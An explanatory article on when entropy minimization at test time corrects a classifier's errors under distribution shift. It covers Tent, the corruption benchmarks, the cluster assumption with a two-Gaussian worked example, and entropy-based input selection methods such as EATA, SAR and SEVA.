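# When entropy minimization corrects errors under distribution shift: the role of preserved class clusters

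## Entropy, distribution shift and adapting a classifier without labels

Entropy minimization adapts a trained classifier to unlabeled data that differ from its training data. For instance, a model trained on clear photographs may have to classify foggy ones that nobody has labeled. The method changes the model's parameters so that its predictions on the foggy photographs become more confident. This often raises accuracy, sometimes by a lot, but sometimes lowers it.

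Confidence here means low entropy. Entropy depends only on the model's own predictions, so a wrong prediction can have entropy as low as a right one. It is therefore puzzling that lowering entropy can correct mistakes, since the obvious way for a classifier to become more confident is to put more probability on the classes it already predicts, including the wrong ones.

### Scores, probabilities and entropy

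All but the last layer of a deep classifier turn an input into a vector of numbers h, its features. The last layer, the classifier head, is linear and gives each class c a score z_c = w_c·h + b_c. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_k exp(z_k), and the model predicts the class with the highest probability. The decision boundary is the set of feature vectors at which two classes tie for the highest score. With only two classes, the boundary is a flat surface and the prediction depends only on the score difference s = z_1 − z_2. The first class gets probability 1/(1 + e^(−s)), which is one half on the boundary and close to 0 or 1 far from it.

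Prediction entropy measures how spread out the probabilities are:

H(p) = −Σ_c p_c log p_c

With natural logarithms, the entropy of the prediction (0.5, 0.5) is 0.69. For (0.95, 0.05) it is 0.049 + 0.150, or about 0.20, and for a prediction with all its probability on one class it is zero. Entropy doesn't depend on which class gets which probability, so (0.05, 0.95) also has an entropy of about 0.20, and a confident error has the same entropy as an equally confident correct answer.

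Entropy can also fall without any prediction changing. For example, tripling the scores (1, 0) to (3, 0) cuts it from 0.58 to 0.19. *ZeroSiam* (2025) describes this shortcut and a worse one, in which the scores of all inputs drift toward one dominant class. *Multi-Hypothesis Test-Time Adaptation to Mitigate Underspecification* (2026) compared runs of one entropy-based method on heavily blurred images, changing only the random seed. Of two such runs, the one that ended with slightly lower entropy (0.241 versus 0.247) was less accurate (34.6% versus 45.1%).

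Entropy minimization cannot correct the prediction for a single input in isolation. In the two-class case, the derivative of entropy with respect to the log-odds s is −s·p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the first class. Gradient descent therefore raises s if it is positive and lowers it if it is negative, so the prediction never flips. Wang, Shelhamer and colleagues (2020) point out this trivial solution in *Tent* and avoid it by minimizing the entropy of a batch of predictions over parameters that the batch shares.

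Entropy minimization can correct errors because inputs share parameters. Suppose two inputs of the same class have score differences of 2 and −0.5, so that the model misclassifies the second, and the only adjustable parameter is an offset added to both. By the formula above, the first input pulls the offset up with a strength of 0.21 and the second pulls it down with a strength of 0.12. The offset rises, and the error is corrected once the second score difference passes zero. But if both inputs had belonged to the other class, the same update would have made a correct prediction wrong. Whether entropy minimization helps therefore depends on a property of the data that the entropy does not measure.

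### Distribution shift and the corruption benchmarks

The data a model was trained on are the source, and the shifted data it must now classify are the target. *A Comprehensive Survey on Test-Time Adaptation under Distribution Shifts* (Liang, He and Tan, 2023) defines a domain as a joint distribution p(x, y) over inputs and labels. A distribution shift is a difference between the source and target distributions. Most research on adaptation concerns covariate shift, where the input distribution p(x) changes but the labeling rule p(y|x) does not, as when a cat is photographed in fog and the correct label is still "cat". *Continual Test-Time Adaptation in Computer Vision* (Maharana, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) also describes label shift and concept shift. In label shift the class frequencies change, as when a diagnostic model moves to a region where the disease is common. In concept shift the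 labeling rule changes, as when road features that meant "safe" on a dry day mean "unsafe" on a wet one.

Under covariate shift, the correct label for each image stays the same, but the relation between a network's features and the labels can change. For example, a network trained on clear images may map foggy cats to the region of feature space where it maps clear dogs. Much of the disagreement about entropy minimization is about how often this happens and whether the classes remain separate when it does.

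The standard test images come from *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019), which introduced programs that corrupt an image in 15 ways, grouped as noise, blur, weather and digital corruptions. For example, Gaussian noise imitates low light, impulse noise imitates bit errors, and motion blur imitates a moving camera. Other types include frost, fog, pixelation and JPEG compression. Each type has five severities, making 75 conditions that range from barely visible damage to images a person would struggle to recognize. ImageNet-C applies them to the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet, which has 1,000 classes. CIFAR-10-C and CIFAR-100-C apply them to the 10,000 test images of two smaller datasets, with 10 and 100 classes. Since every corrupted image is a copy of a labeled one, researchers can adapt a model without the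 labels and then use them to score it.

These are average-case tests. The damage is not chosen to fool a particular model, and the set of classes stays the same. Results on them describe controlled covariate shift and may not carry over to shifts in real use.

### Tent

Wang and colleagues named their method Tent, for test entropy. It works on networks with batch-normalization layers, which standardize the values inside the network channel by channel (a channel is one of the parallel feature maps in a layer). For a value x in a given channel, the layer outputs

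x′ = γ·(x − μ)/σ + β

Here μ and σ are the channel's mean and standard deviation, which are statistics of the data, and γ and β are a scale and a shift learned in training. If fog raises a channel's typical value from 0 to 2, a layer that still subtracts the source mean passes the whole displacement on to the next layer. Tent deals with the statistics and the learned parameters separately:

1. It discards the source values of μ and σ and computes new ones from the current batch of target inputs, layer by layer, as the batch passes through the network.
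2. It outputs predictions for the batch and takes their mean entropy.
3. It computes the gradient of that entropy with respect to every γ and β and takes one step downhill, γ ← γ − η·∂H/∂γ and likewise for β, with a small step size η.
4. It moves on to the next batch, which is the first to feel the update.

The scales and shifts make up less than 1% of the parameters, and the rest stay fixed. Wang and colleagues kept the update this small because the trained weights are the only remaining trace of the source data, and large changes could ruin them. Their ablations support this choice. Updating all the parameters never improved on the unadapted model, and updating only the last layer helped at first but later hurt performance.

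The head is frozen, so the decision boundary stays fixed in feature space, and an input's prediction changes only if its features cross that boundary. It is often easier to picture the features as fixed and the boundary as moving, which gives the same predictions. Suppose the update adds the same vector d to every feature vector. The score difference w·h + b becomes w·(h + d) + b, which equals w·h + (b + w·d), the result the old features would get from a head with a different offset. Similarly, stretching the features is equivalent to changing w. Tent's real updates pass through many nonlinear layers, so the equivalent boundary would be curved and the match is looser, but the picture is still useful for reasoning about which inputs end up on which side. It doesn't show how the features themselves change, such as whether they bunch together or drift away from where the source features lay.

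On ImageNet-C, averaged over all corruptions and severities, Tent reached an error of 44.0%. New normalization statistics alone gave 49.9%, and the best previous method, which trained with adversarial noise, gave 50.2%. On CIFAR-10-C at severity 5, the error fell from 40.8% without adaptation to 17.3% with new statistics and 14.3% with Tent. The corresponding figures for CIFAR-100-C were 67.2%, 42.6% and 37.3%.

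The middle number in each series shows the effect of step 1, which involves no entropy. On the two CIFAR benchmarks, this step accounts for more than four fifths of the total gain. Guha Majumdar and Saha (2026), in *When Test-Time Adaptation Helps, Harms, or Becomes Inactive*, found the same or a larger share across all 75 conditions of CIFAR-10-C. New statistics raised accuracy by 12.17 percentage points on average, and Tent raised it by 13.29. The entropy step therefore added about one point, though Tent was ahead at every severity. Both methods fell below the unadapted model in a handful of conditions, mostly mild changes of brightness, fog or contrast where that model was already at least 90% accurate. The pattern was nearly identical with and without the entropy step, so the re-estimated statistics are the likelier cause. The effect of entropy minimization has to be measured as the difference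 between Tent and new statistics, because Tent's gain over the unadapted model overstates it.

That difference is real on the harder benchmarks. It also extends to inputs that were not used for the update. When Wang and colleagues adapted on a separate set of corrupted CIFAR-100 images, test error fell further, to 34.2%. In plots for images with Gaussian noise, new statistics brought the features closer to those of the clean images, whereas Tent moved them away from the clean ones and closer to those of a model adapted with the true labels.

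Tent did not improve results on CIFAR-10.1 or ImageNetV2, two test sets that other researchers built by repeating the original collection procedures, even though models make more errors on them than on the original test sets. It also raised the error in one of the digit-recognition shifts.

Later methods have outperformed Tent. Rusak, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning*, report mean corruption error, a score for ImageNet-C that divides a model's errors by those of AlexNet, an older network, before averaging. An unadapted ResNet-50 scored 76.7. New normalization statistics lowered this to 62.2, Tent lowered it to 53.5, and the same entropy objective with better tuning reached 51.6. In the comparison by Maharana and colleagues, at severity 5 and without resetting the model between corruption types, Tent's error on ImageNet-C was 62.5% and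 the best method's was 54.8%. Under the same protocol, Tent did no better than new normalization statistics on CIFAR-10-C, with an error of 20.7% against 20.4%.

### Pseudo-labels and self-training

Entropy minimization belongs to the older family of self-training methods, which train a model on its own pseudo-labels. A pseudo-label is a class that the model predicts and that is then treated as the true label. Rusak and colleagues write the variants in one notation, with a teacher network that supplies labels and a student that learns from them. With hard pseudo-labels, the student's loss is −log p^s_i, where i is the teacher's top class. With soft pseudo-labels, the loss is −Σ_j p^t_j log p^s_j, so the student learns from the teacher's full set of probabilities. If the teacher is the student itself, updated at every instant, the soft loss becomes the entropy of the student's predictions.

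Hard pseudo-labels and entropy minimization push any one prediction in the same direction, but with different strength. In the two-class case, the push from a hard pseudo-label is one minus the probability of the predicted class. This is greatest at the boundary, where the push from entropy is zero. In the earlier example of two inputs, hard pseudo-labels would pull the offset up with a strength of 0.12 and down with 0.38, so the error would stay. Leaving out the uncertain input reverses the net pull, which is one reason why self-training methods often keep only pseudo-labels above a confidence threshold. On the ImageNet-C corruptions that Rusak and colleagues set aside for tuning, a threshold of 0.5 lowered the mean corruption error of hard pseudo-labeling from 53.8 to 51.9. Entropy minimization reached 50.0 without a threshold. Results about self-training therefore apply broadly to entropy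 minimization, but the details can differ.

### Four views of when errors get corrected

Because a classifier uses the same parameters for every input, adapting it to some inputs can change its predictions for others. Researchers disagree about what conditions are needed for these changes to make the predictions more accurate.

On the cluster view, whether entropy minimization corrects errors depends on where the target features lie. The inputs of each class must still form one dense cluster of feature vectors, separated from the next by a sparsely populated gap. The errors must lie near the decision boundary, where the shift has left it cutting off the edge of a cluster. The correctly classified bulk of the cluster can then pull the misclassified points across the boundary. Press, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2024), in *The Entropy Enigma*, observed features tightening into clusters as Tent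 ran.

The confidence view concerns predictions rather than geometry. It assumes that low-entropy predictions are mostly right, so reinforcing them adjusts the shared parameters in a direction that also suits the uncertain inputs. Wang and colleagues used this reasoning to motivate Tent, with plots of entropy against error. *Dual Strategies for Test-Time Adaptation* (2026) attributes the same assumption to a line of Tent's successors, some of which drop high-entropy inputs before each update.

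The alignment view requires the shift to move the features of all classes in roughly the same way, so that their arrangement stays intact but is in the wrong position relative to the fixed head. Moving the features back then corrects the errors, and minimizing entropy is at most one way to do this. *NEO* (2025) instead subtracts the running mean of the target features and passes the centered result to the unchanged head. The alignment view fits well with the large share of Tent's gains that comes from new statistics, but less well with the movement of Tent's features away from the clean ones.

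On the gradual view, the model must already be mostly right on the data it adapts to. A large shift rules that out unless intermediate domains, unlabeled data lying between source and target, divide it into small steps. The idea comes from Kumar and colleagues, who found in 2020 that self-training works better when the data change slowly. Rusak and colleagues applied their shifts all at once, and at severity 5 of ImageNet-C they cut a ResNet-50's error from 82.0% to 54.7%, although fewer than one in five of its starting predictions were right. Part of that reduction came from new normalization statistics rather than entropy minimization, but the result is still hard to reconcile with a strict reading of "mostly right".

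## The cluster view: sharpening moves the boundary into the gap between classes

The cluster view is older than research on distribution shift. It comes from semi-supervised learning, where a classifier learns from a few labeled examples and many unlabeled ones. Unlabeled inputs don't directly show where one class ends and the next begins, so learning from them requires an assumption that links the distribution of the inputs to their labels.

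### The cluster assumption and the entropy penalty

The most common link is the cluster assumption that two inputs in the same cluster probably belong to the same class. The textbook chapter *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning* gives a second form, low-density separation, which requires the decision boundary to lie where data points are sparse. The two forms are equivalent because a boundary through a dense region would cut a cluster into two classes. For example, an image on the boundary between handwritten 0s and 1s would look like a very elongated zero, which people rarely write.

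Rigollet's *Generalization Error Bounds in Semi-Supervised Classification Under the Cluster Assumption* credits the assumption to Seeger in 2000. Chapelle and Zien's *Semi-Supervised Classification by Low Density Separation* (2005) uses the second form of the assumption. Self-training dates from the 1960s, but its assumptions about the data were often unclear because its effect depends on the learning method it uses. If that method only minimizes the number of errors, retraining changes nothing, because the current classifier makes no errors on its own labels. If the method instead maximizes the margin, the boundary moves away from the unlabeled points.

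The original assumption allows a class to have several clusters. The version used to explain adaptation requires one cluster per class because, without labels, a gap between two classes can't be told apart from a gap within one. If photographs of cats formed separate clusters for day and night, a boundary between them would also lie in a low-density region.

In 2004, Grandvalet and Bengio, in *Semi-supervised Learning by Entropy Minimization*, turned the assumption into a loss function. They started from earlier theoretical results, which showed for some families of distributions that unlabeled examples become less informative as the classes overlap more. The entropy of the label given the input measures this overlap, so they added it to the usual loss as a penalty:

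loss = −Σ_labeled log p(y|x) + λ·Σ_unlabeled H(p(x))

The weight λ controls how much the unlabeled data count. Tent's objective is the second sum without the first.

They tested the penalty on two Gaussian classes in 50 dimensions that overlapped enough for the best possible classifier to get between 1% and 20% of inputs wrong. Averaged over 75 combinations of overlap and sample size, logistic regression had an error of 14.9% without the penalty and 14.1% with it, compared with 10.4% when all the labels were known. Unlabeled data helped mostly where the overlap was small, which is consistent with the distance between the classes. When the best possible error is 5%, the class centers are 3.3 standard deviations apart and the density dips clearly between them. At 20%, the centers are 1.7 standard deviations apart, which is too close for any dip.

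Grandvalet and Bengio also tested a case where the assumption fails. They kept two Gaussian clusters but set each label by comparing the first two coordinates, so the true boundary ran through the middle of both clusters. A mixture model that treats each cluster as a class got steadily worse as the amount of unlabeled data grew. Logistic regression did about as well with the entropy penalty as without it, because cross-validation on the labeled examples set λ close to zero. Tent lacks this safeguard because it has no target labels for detecting a mismatch between clusters and classes.

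Another difficulty is that the loss measures entropy only at the data points. A flexible classifier can have low entropy even with a boundary through the middle of a cluster, if it switches abruptly from one confident prediction to another between neighboring points. Grandvalet and Bengio therefore added a penalty for abrupt changes. *Virtual Adversarial Training in Feature Space to Improve Unsupervised Video Domain Adaptation* (2020) goes further, arguing that entropy minimization only makes a model confident about each point, and that a large feature space is so sparsely populated that many misplaced boundaries would give low entropy. Tent has no smoothness penalty, but its small set of adjustable parameters may limit how irregular the boundary can become.

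### Applying the assumption to shifted data

Shu, Bui and colleagues (2018), in *A DIRT-T Approach to Unsupervised Domain Adaptation*, brought the assumption to distribution shift. They supposed that the classifier that is best on the source data cuts through clusters in the target data, and that moving its boundary out of those clusters would improve it. They did this in two stages:

1. VADA trains a network on labeled source data and unlabeled target data together. Its loss combines the usual classification loss, a term that makes source and target features hard to tell apart, the entropy of the target predictions, and a smoothness penalty for predictions that change when an input changes slightly.
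2. DIRT-T starts from the VADA network and drops the source data. It minimizes only the entropy and the smoothness penalty on the target data, with a further penalty on each step for changing the predictions too much.

The second stage resembles Tent, but it updates the whole network over many passes. Shu and colleagues said that for this stage to work, the cluster assumption must hold on the target data and the initial pseudo-labels must be similar enough to the true labels, though they did not specify how similar.

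Their ablations come close to isolating the effect of entropy. Without the smoothness penalty in either stage, the second stage raised accuracy from 83.1% to 96.3% on the task of adapting from SVHN (photographs of house numbers) to MNIST (handwritten digits). Restoring the penalty in the second stage brought accuracy to 99.4%. In the other five tasks with this comparison, the second stage without the penalty added only 0.6 to 1.8 percentage points. Entropy minimization therefore helped in all six tasks, but the large gain came on a target with clearly separated clusters.

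Shu and colleagues found a similar contrast when they removed the limit on how fast predictions could change. On MNIST, plain gradient descent improved accuracy at first, with occasional sharp drops when the classifier changed too much in one step. On CIFAR-10, with the similar object dataset STL-10 as the source, accuracy fell immediately. They attributed this to the less obvious clusters in CIFAR-10. This is plausible, but they did not measure the clusters in this comparison, and the two tasks differ in other ways.

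In a non-vision task, the network had to recognize people's movements from Wi-Fi signals, with one room as the source and another as the target. VADA raised accuracy from 35.7% to 53.0%, and DIRT-T left it at 53.0%. Shu and colleagues explained that VADA had already produced strong clusters in the target data, leaving little to refine. Yet 47% of the predictions were still wrong, so strong clusters are not enough to ensure correct labels. If the boundary already lies in the gaps and a whole cluster has the wrong label, lowering the entropy further creates no pressure to change that label.

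Shu and colleagues used 1,000 labeled target examples per task to choose the weights of the loss terms, including the entropy term, so these results are not entirely label-free.

### Two Gaussian clusters and one threshold

A one-dimensional example shows when the boundary moves into the gap and when it moves away from it. Let the features of two equally frequent classes follow Gaussian distributions with centers at −2 and +2 and a standard deviation of 1. The classifier gives the right-hand class the probability

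p(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−a(x − b)))

Its decision boundary is the threshold b, and its slope a controls how quickly confidence grows with distance from b. Training on the source data puts b at 0, where the error is 2.3%.

Let f(x) be the density of the features, regardless of class, and let h(s) be the entropy of a two-class prediction with score difference s. Substituting s = a(x − b), the expected entropy is

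E[H] = ∫ h(a(x − b)) f(x) dx = (1/a) ∫ h(s) f(b + s/a) ds

The function h is a narrow hump, with a height of 0.69 at s = 0 and only 0.04 at s = ±5. If a is 10, almost all the entropy comes from features within half a unit of the threshold. The density changes little over such a narrow strip, so f(b) can replace f(b + s/a). What remains is the area under the hump, ∫ h(s) ds. Integration by parts turns this into ∫ s²p(1 − p) ds, the variance of the standard logistic distribution, which is π²/3. So for a steep classifier

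E[H] ≈ (π²/3a)·f(b)

For a fixed slope, expected entropy is proportional to the data density at the threshold, so gradient descent on the entropy moves b toward lower density.

The gradient for individual points gives the same result. Each point pushes the threshold away from itself, most strongly at a score difference of about 1.5 and hardly at all when the point is far away. The threshold therefore moves away from the side with more points nearby. When the slope is steep, points at the center of a cluster have almost no direct influence, and the cluster moves the threshold mainly because its density rises toward the center.

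Shifting all the data by +1 moves the centers to −1 and 3 but leaves the threshold b at 0. The error rises to 8.0%, nearly all of it from the left-hand class. The density falls from 0.123 at the threshold to a minimum of 0.054 at 1, midway between the centers. Entropy minimization moves b from 0 to 1, and the error returns to 2.3%.

With a shift of +2.5, the centers are at 0.5 and 4.5, and the threshold lies to the left of both. The density now falls to the left, so b moves left and never meets another rise. The error grows from 34.6% to 50%, as the classifier comes to assign every input to the right-hand class. This is collapse, even though the clusters are as well separated as before and a threshold at 2.5 would give an error of 2.3%. The change from success to collapse happens at a shift of almost exactly 2:

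| Shift | Cluster centers | Error at the start | Threshold moves from 0 to | Error at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −2 and 2 | 2.3% | 0 | 2.3% |
| +1 | −1 and 3 | 8.0% | 1 | 2.3% |
| +1.9 | −0.1 and 3.9 | 23.0% | 1.9 | 2.3% |
| +2.1 | 0.1 and 4.1 | 27.0% | −∞ | 50% |
| +2.5 | 0.5 and 4.5 | 34.6% | −∞ | 50% |

The example gives three conditions for entropy minimization to correct errors:

1. There must be a gap between the classes. For two equally frequent Gaussian classes with the same standard deviation, the density has a dip only if the centers are more than two standard deviations apart.
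2. The threshold must start between the two centers. Otherwise the nearest low-density region is the empty space outside both clusters.
3. The errors must lie mostly near the threshold. This largely follows from the other two conditions. After the shift of +1, 85% of the errors lie between 0 and 1, and these are the errors that the move corrects. After the shift of +2.5, the errors include the center of the left-hand cluster, and 45% of them are more than one unit from the threshold.

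Starting accuracy predicts the outcome poorly near the critical shift. A classifier with 77% accuracy recovers fully, while one with 73% accuracy collapses. But in this example, the threshold lies between the centers exactly when the classifier is right about more than half of each class. We therefore can't tell from this example whether the clusters matter in themselves or only because they coincide with a mostly correct starting classifier. The equivalence depends on the symmetry of the Gaussians, and other distributions need their own proofs.

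The formula also allows entropy to fall through greater confidence alone, with no change in predictions. After the shift of +1, moving the threshold into the gap cuts the entropy by 56%. Raising the slope from 10 to about 23 with the threshold still at 0 cuts it by the same amount but leaves the error at 8.0%. Gradient descent on both parameters partly moves the threshold and partly raises the slope. The gradient with respect to b is proportional to 1/a, so a steeper slope weakens it, and early sharpening slows the boundary's movement.

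### An example without a gap

Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, used almost the same example to argue against entropy minimization. Their classes are Gaussians centered at −1 and +1, again with a standard deviation of 1, and their classifier starts with the best possible threshold, at 0. They minimized entropy over 200 steps on batches of 64 points. The classifier collapsed to a single class whether they shifted the data by +1 or left it unshifted.

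The case without a shift shows why the gap matters. The threshold starts midway between the centers, and the errors lie around it. Because the centers are exactly two standard deviations apart, the density has a single flat peak at 0 and no dip. The best threshold is therefore at the point of highest density, and after any small random step to one side, it keeps moving in that direction. The best slope for these classes is only 2, so the entropy depends on an average of the density over a wider strip than in the steep case, but averaging cannot create a dip in a single-peaked density like this one.

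After the shift, the centers are at 0 and 2, and the threshold is at the left-hand center, which gives a starting error of 26%. A threshold at 1, midway between the centers, would lower the error to 16%, the best possible. But the density now peaks there, so entropy minimization moves the threshold away from it.

Bar and colleagues propose matching entropies instead of minimizing them. Their method, POEM, records the distribution of prediction entropies on source data and adapts the classifier until the target entropies follow the same distribution. In the example, this leaves the threshold near 0 when there is no shift and recovers the original accuracy after the shift of +1. It needs no gap between the classes, because the shift moved both by the same amount and moving the threshold with them restores the old entropies.

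The cluster view predicts failure for classes that overlap this much, so the collapse in this example is weak evidence against it. With centers at −2 and +2 and the same shift of +1, entropy minimization would have moved the threshold to the correct place.

### Adapting a deep network as a form of clustering

*Improving Entropy-Based Test-Time Adaptation from a Clustering View* (Lin, Lai and colleagues, 2023) relates Tent's updates of deep networks to k-means, a standard clustering algorithm. K-means alternates between assigning each point to the nearest center and moving each center to the mean of its assigned points. Tent's forward pass corresponds to the assignment step because it gives each input a most probable class. Its gradient step corresponds to the update step because it changes the shared parameters to raise the probabilities of those classes. An input near the boundary can then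 have a different most probable class in the next round, just as a point in k-means can change clusters after the centers move.

Alternating between assigning labels and updating the classifier predates deep adaptation. The textbook that opens with *Introduction to Semi-Supervised Learning* also contains a two-step algorithm for the entropy penalty. The first step labels each unlabeled input with a sharpened version of its current prediction, obtained by raising the probabilities to the power 1/(1 − λ) and rescaling them to sum to one. With λ = 0.5, (0.80, 0.20) becomes (0.94, 0.06). The second step fits the classifier to these labels. As λ approaches 1, the labels become hard pseudo-labels and the algorithm becomes self-training.

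K-means depends heavily on its initial centers, and Lin and colleagues conclude that adaptation depends in the same way on its first assignments. This matches the condition that the threshold must start between the clusters. They also stress that the update must combine several inputs. With batches of 20 images, Tent raised accuracy from 56.5% to 78.7% on CIFAR-10-C and from 18.0% to 39.5% on ImageNet-C. With one image at a time, accuracy fell to 10.0% and 0.1%, which is chance level for 10 and 1,000 classes. But Tent would then also have to estimate its normalization statistics from a single image, and the experiment doesn't separate this problem from the lack of other inputs in the update.

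The comparison with k-means has a limit. In k-means, every point in a cluster has equal weight in the new center, whereas entropy gives almost no weight to points that the model already classifies confidently. Ma, Li and Xiang (2025), in *Decoupled Entropy Minimization*, trace this to two opposing parts of the entropy. Writing the probabilities in terms of the class scores z gives

H = −Σ_i p_i z_i + log Σ_i exp(z_i)

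Minimizing the first part favors classes that already have high scores and so gathers inputs into clusters. Minimizing the second part lowers every score in proportion to its probability, which mostly affects the leading class. Under gradient descent, the first part changes the score z_i by p_i(1 + z_i − z̄), where z̄ = Σ_k p_k z_k is the average score weighted by probability, and the second part changes it by −p_i. The sum is

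−∂H/∂z_i = p_i(z_i − z̄)

Sharpening raises a class's score if it is above the weighted average and lowers it if it is below. For scores of 2 and 0, the gathering part pushes the leading score up by 1.09 and the opposing part pushes it down by 0.88, for a net push of 0.21. For scores of 6 and 0, the two pushes are 1.01 and 1.00, and the net push is only 0.015. Ma and colleagues call this shrinking of the net push reward collapse. They consider it a defect because the most confident inputs should be the most reliable.

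The two parts were tested by running Tent on 15 shifted versions of the target data. With a ResNet-50, dropping the opposing part and minimizing only the gathering part raised accuracy from 40.0% to 41.7% when the model adapted to each shift separately, and from 31.2% to 36.1% when the shifts came one after another. With a vision transformer, the same change raised accuracy from 58.6% to 63.0% on the sequence but lowered it from 53.1% to 48.6% on separate shifts, so removing the opposing part can reduce accuracy. The opposing part also corrects for a change that has no effect on the predictions. Adding the same constant to every score lowers the gathering part without changing any probability, and the opposing part cancels this exactly.

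Ma and colleagues then rescaled the gathering part so that confident inputs keep their influence, and replaced the opposing part with a penalty on classes that the model currently predicts often. The penalty addresses prediction bias. On noisy ImageNet-C images with equally frequent classes, entropy minimization had made the model predict some classes far more often than others. On separate shifts, the rescaling alone raised Tent's accuracy by 3.7 points with the ResNet-50 and 0.9 with the transformer. The penalty alone raised it by 4.4 and 5.0 points, and both changes together raised it by 4.8 and 8.4.

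The two-Gaussian example suggests why the penalty helps. After the shift of +2.5, the starting classifier assigns 85% of the inputs to the right-hand class. A strong enough penalty on that class would push the threshold to the right, past the center of the left-hand cluster and into the gap. Giving confident inputs more influence would not help here, because many confident predictions for the right-hand class are wrong.

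## The confidence view: predictions with low entropy are mostly right

According to the confidence view, most low-entropy predictions stay right after a shift, so a model can learn from its own output. On this view, cases like the shift of +2.5, where many confident predictions are wrong, are the exception.

### Certainty as supervision

The main evidence behind Tent was a plot comparing the entropy of a network's predictions on CIFAR-100-C with their error rate. Predictions with lower entropy had lower error, from which Wang and colleagues concluded that certainty can serve as supervision during testing.

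When a prediction is right, lowering its entropy moves probability toward the true class, much as training on the true label would. Because the parameters are shared, this change carries over to inputs the model is unsure about. Wrong predictions also change these parameters, but with many classes they need not change them in the same direction. If a network assigns noisy photographs of cats to dozens of wrong classes, the resulting updates may partly cancel, while the updates from correct predictions add up. Only the predictions that dominate the update have to be mostly right, so the view is compatible with low starting accuracy. Rusak and colleagues' models, for example, recovered from an accuracy of 20% or less.

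The plot shows that entropy correlates with error, but it doesn't show that the confident inputs correct the others. Wang and colleagues also compared the change in entropy with the change in classification loss across all 75 conditions of CIFAR-100-C. Entropy and loss both fell in most conditions, but the rank correlation between their changes was only 0.22, so the size of the drop in entropy poorly predicts how much the loss improves.

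### Selecting and weighting inputs by entropy

Plain entropy minimization gives confident predictions almost no weight, which is a problem if they are the ones worth learning from. Several successors to Tent therefore drop uncertain inputs or give confident ones more weight.

Niu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Test-Time Model Adaptation without Forgetting*, first checked which inputs matter. They sorted ImageNet-C images with Gaussian noise of severity 3 by entropy, ran Tent on only the lowest or highest part of the ranking, and tested the result on all the images. Low-entropy images contributed more to accuracy, and adding the images with the highest entropy reduced it. Their method, EATA, gives each input the weight

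S(x) = exp(E₀ − H(x)) if H(x) < E₀, and 0 otherwise

The threshold E₀ is 0.4 times the logarithm of the number of classes. For ImageNet this is 2.76, the entropy of an even spread over about 16 of the 1,000 classes, so an input can pass while the model is far from certain. An input's weight rises from 1.3 at an entropy of 2.5 to 9.6 at an entropy of 0.5. EATA also skips inputs whose predicted probabilities resemble the running average of earlier ones, mainly to save computation.

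On Gaussian noise, the entropy weights lowered Tent's error from 45.3% to 43.0% at severity 3 and from 71.6% to 65.7% at severity 5, although the model learned from only 76% and 53% of the images. Also skipping redundant inputs lowered the error to 42.6% and 65.0%. The comparison doesn't separate the benefit of dropping uncertain inputs from that of giving the rest more weight, since every retained input has a weight above 1.

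The same group gave a different reason for selection a year later. Niu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Stable Test-Time Adaptation in Dynamic Wild World*, studied networks that normalize each input separately and so don't depend on batch statistics. On severe Gaussian noise, a ResNet-50 of this kind collapsed under entropy minimization. The size of its gradients jumped as the collapse began and then fell almost to zero. Gradient sizes vary too much between models and shifts for one cutoff to work everywhere, so their method, SAR, uses entropy as a stand-in and drops inputs above the same threshold as EATA. It then deals with the large gradients that remain in three steps:

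1. It finds the small change to the parameters, within a fixed radius, that raises the entropy most.
2. It computes the gradient at that changed setting and applies it to the original parameters. This favors flat regions, where a bad update does little damage.
3. It restores the starting parameters if the running average of the entropy becomes very small, which is a sign of collapse.

SAR's selection rule aims to remove large, noisy gradients, whether or not the predictions behind them are wrong. Its success supports the confidence view less than EATA's does, because the rule could work even if low entropy were a poor sign of correctness. *Adapt in the Wild* (2025) extends SAR and still selects low-entropy inputs, but adds penalties on the features to prevent collapse.

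*Entropy is not Enough for Test-Time Adaptation* (2024) argues that a confident input can still be harmful. Its appendix analyzes a linear model with two classes, +1 and −1. An update on an input v with pseudo-label ŷ changes the gap between the average scores of the two classes by an amount proportional to

ŷ v·(m₊ − m₋)

where m₊ and m₋ are the average inputs of the two classes. If this is negative, the update brings the classes closer together, however low the entropy was. The resulting method, DeYO, adds a second test to the entropy threshold. It destroys the shape of the object, for instance by shuffling patches of the image, and checks how far the probability of the predicted class falls. If the probability barely changes, the prediction probably relied on background or texture, and DeYO leaves the input out.

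Hu, Hu and Duan (2025), in *SEVA*, measured the effect of selection on its own. They replaced entropy with a related quantity that also depends on which classes the model is torn between:

Σ_j p̄_j log Σ_i (p_i/p_j)·exp(½(w_j − w_i)ᵀΣ(w_j − w_i))

Here w_j is the classifier head's weight vector for class j, Σ is the covariance of small random changes to the features, and p̄ is the prediction after allowing for those changes. If Σ is zero, the formula reduces to ordinary entropy. Otherwise, an input whose prediction is split between two very different classes gets a higher value than one split between two similar dog breeds, so the method is more likely to drop the first input.

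SAR and SEVA share a demanding test, with ImageNet-C at severity 5 and images arriving class by class. The table gives the average accuracy over the 15 corruption types when selection is the only addition to entropy minimization:

| Model | Selection rule | No adaptation | Entropy minimization | With selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | SAR | 30.6% | 24.6% | 31.7% |
| ResNet-50 | SEVA | 30.6% | 24.6% | 39.5% |
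| Vision transformer | SAR | 29.9% | 47.6% | 53.1% |
| Vision transformer | SEVA | 29.9% | 47.6% | 54.9% |

The gains behind these averages are uneven. About 90% of the improvement from SAR's rule on the ResNet-50 comes from the three noise corruptions, where entropy minimization alone had reduced accuracy to about 4%. With SAR's rule, the model still collapsed on fog, where accuracy fell from 33.6% before adaptation to 2.4%. SEVA's rule prevented that collapse and reached 51.2%. But on the vision transformer, the same rule helped with only five corruptions and reduced accuracy on the other ten by an average of 5.8 points. On fog, accuracy fell from 69.6% to 60.4%.

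Selection therefore mostly protects against collapse. Where entropy minimization was already working, the inputs that SEVA's rule discarded seem to have been useful, though discarding them also meant that the model made fewer updates. These results all involve corruptions, but selection can also help with changes of style. On ImageNet-R, which contains paintings, cartoons and other renditions of ImageNet classes, Niu and colleagues found that EATA's rules for weighting and skipping inputs lowered Tent's error from 57.7% to 54.5%.

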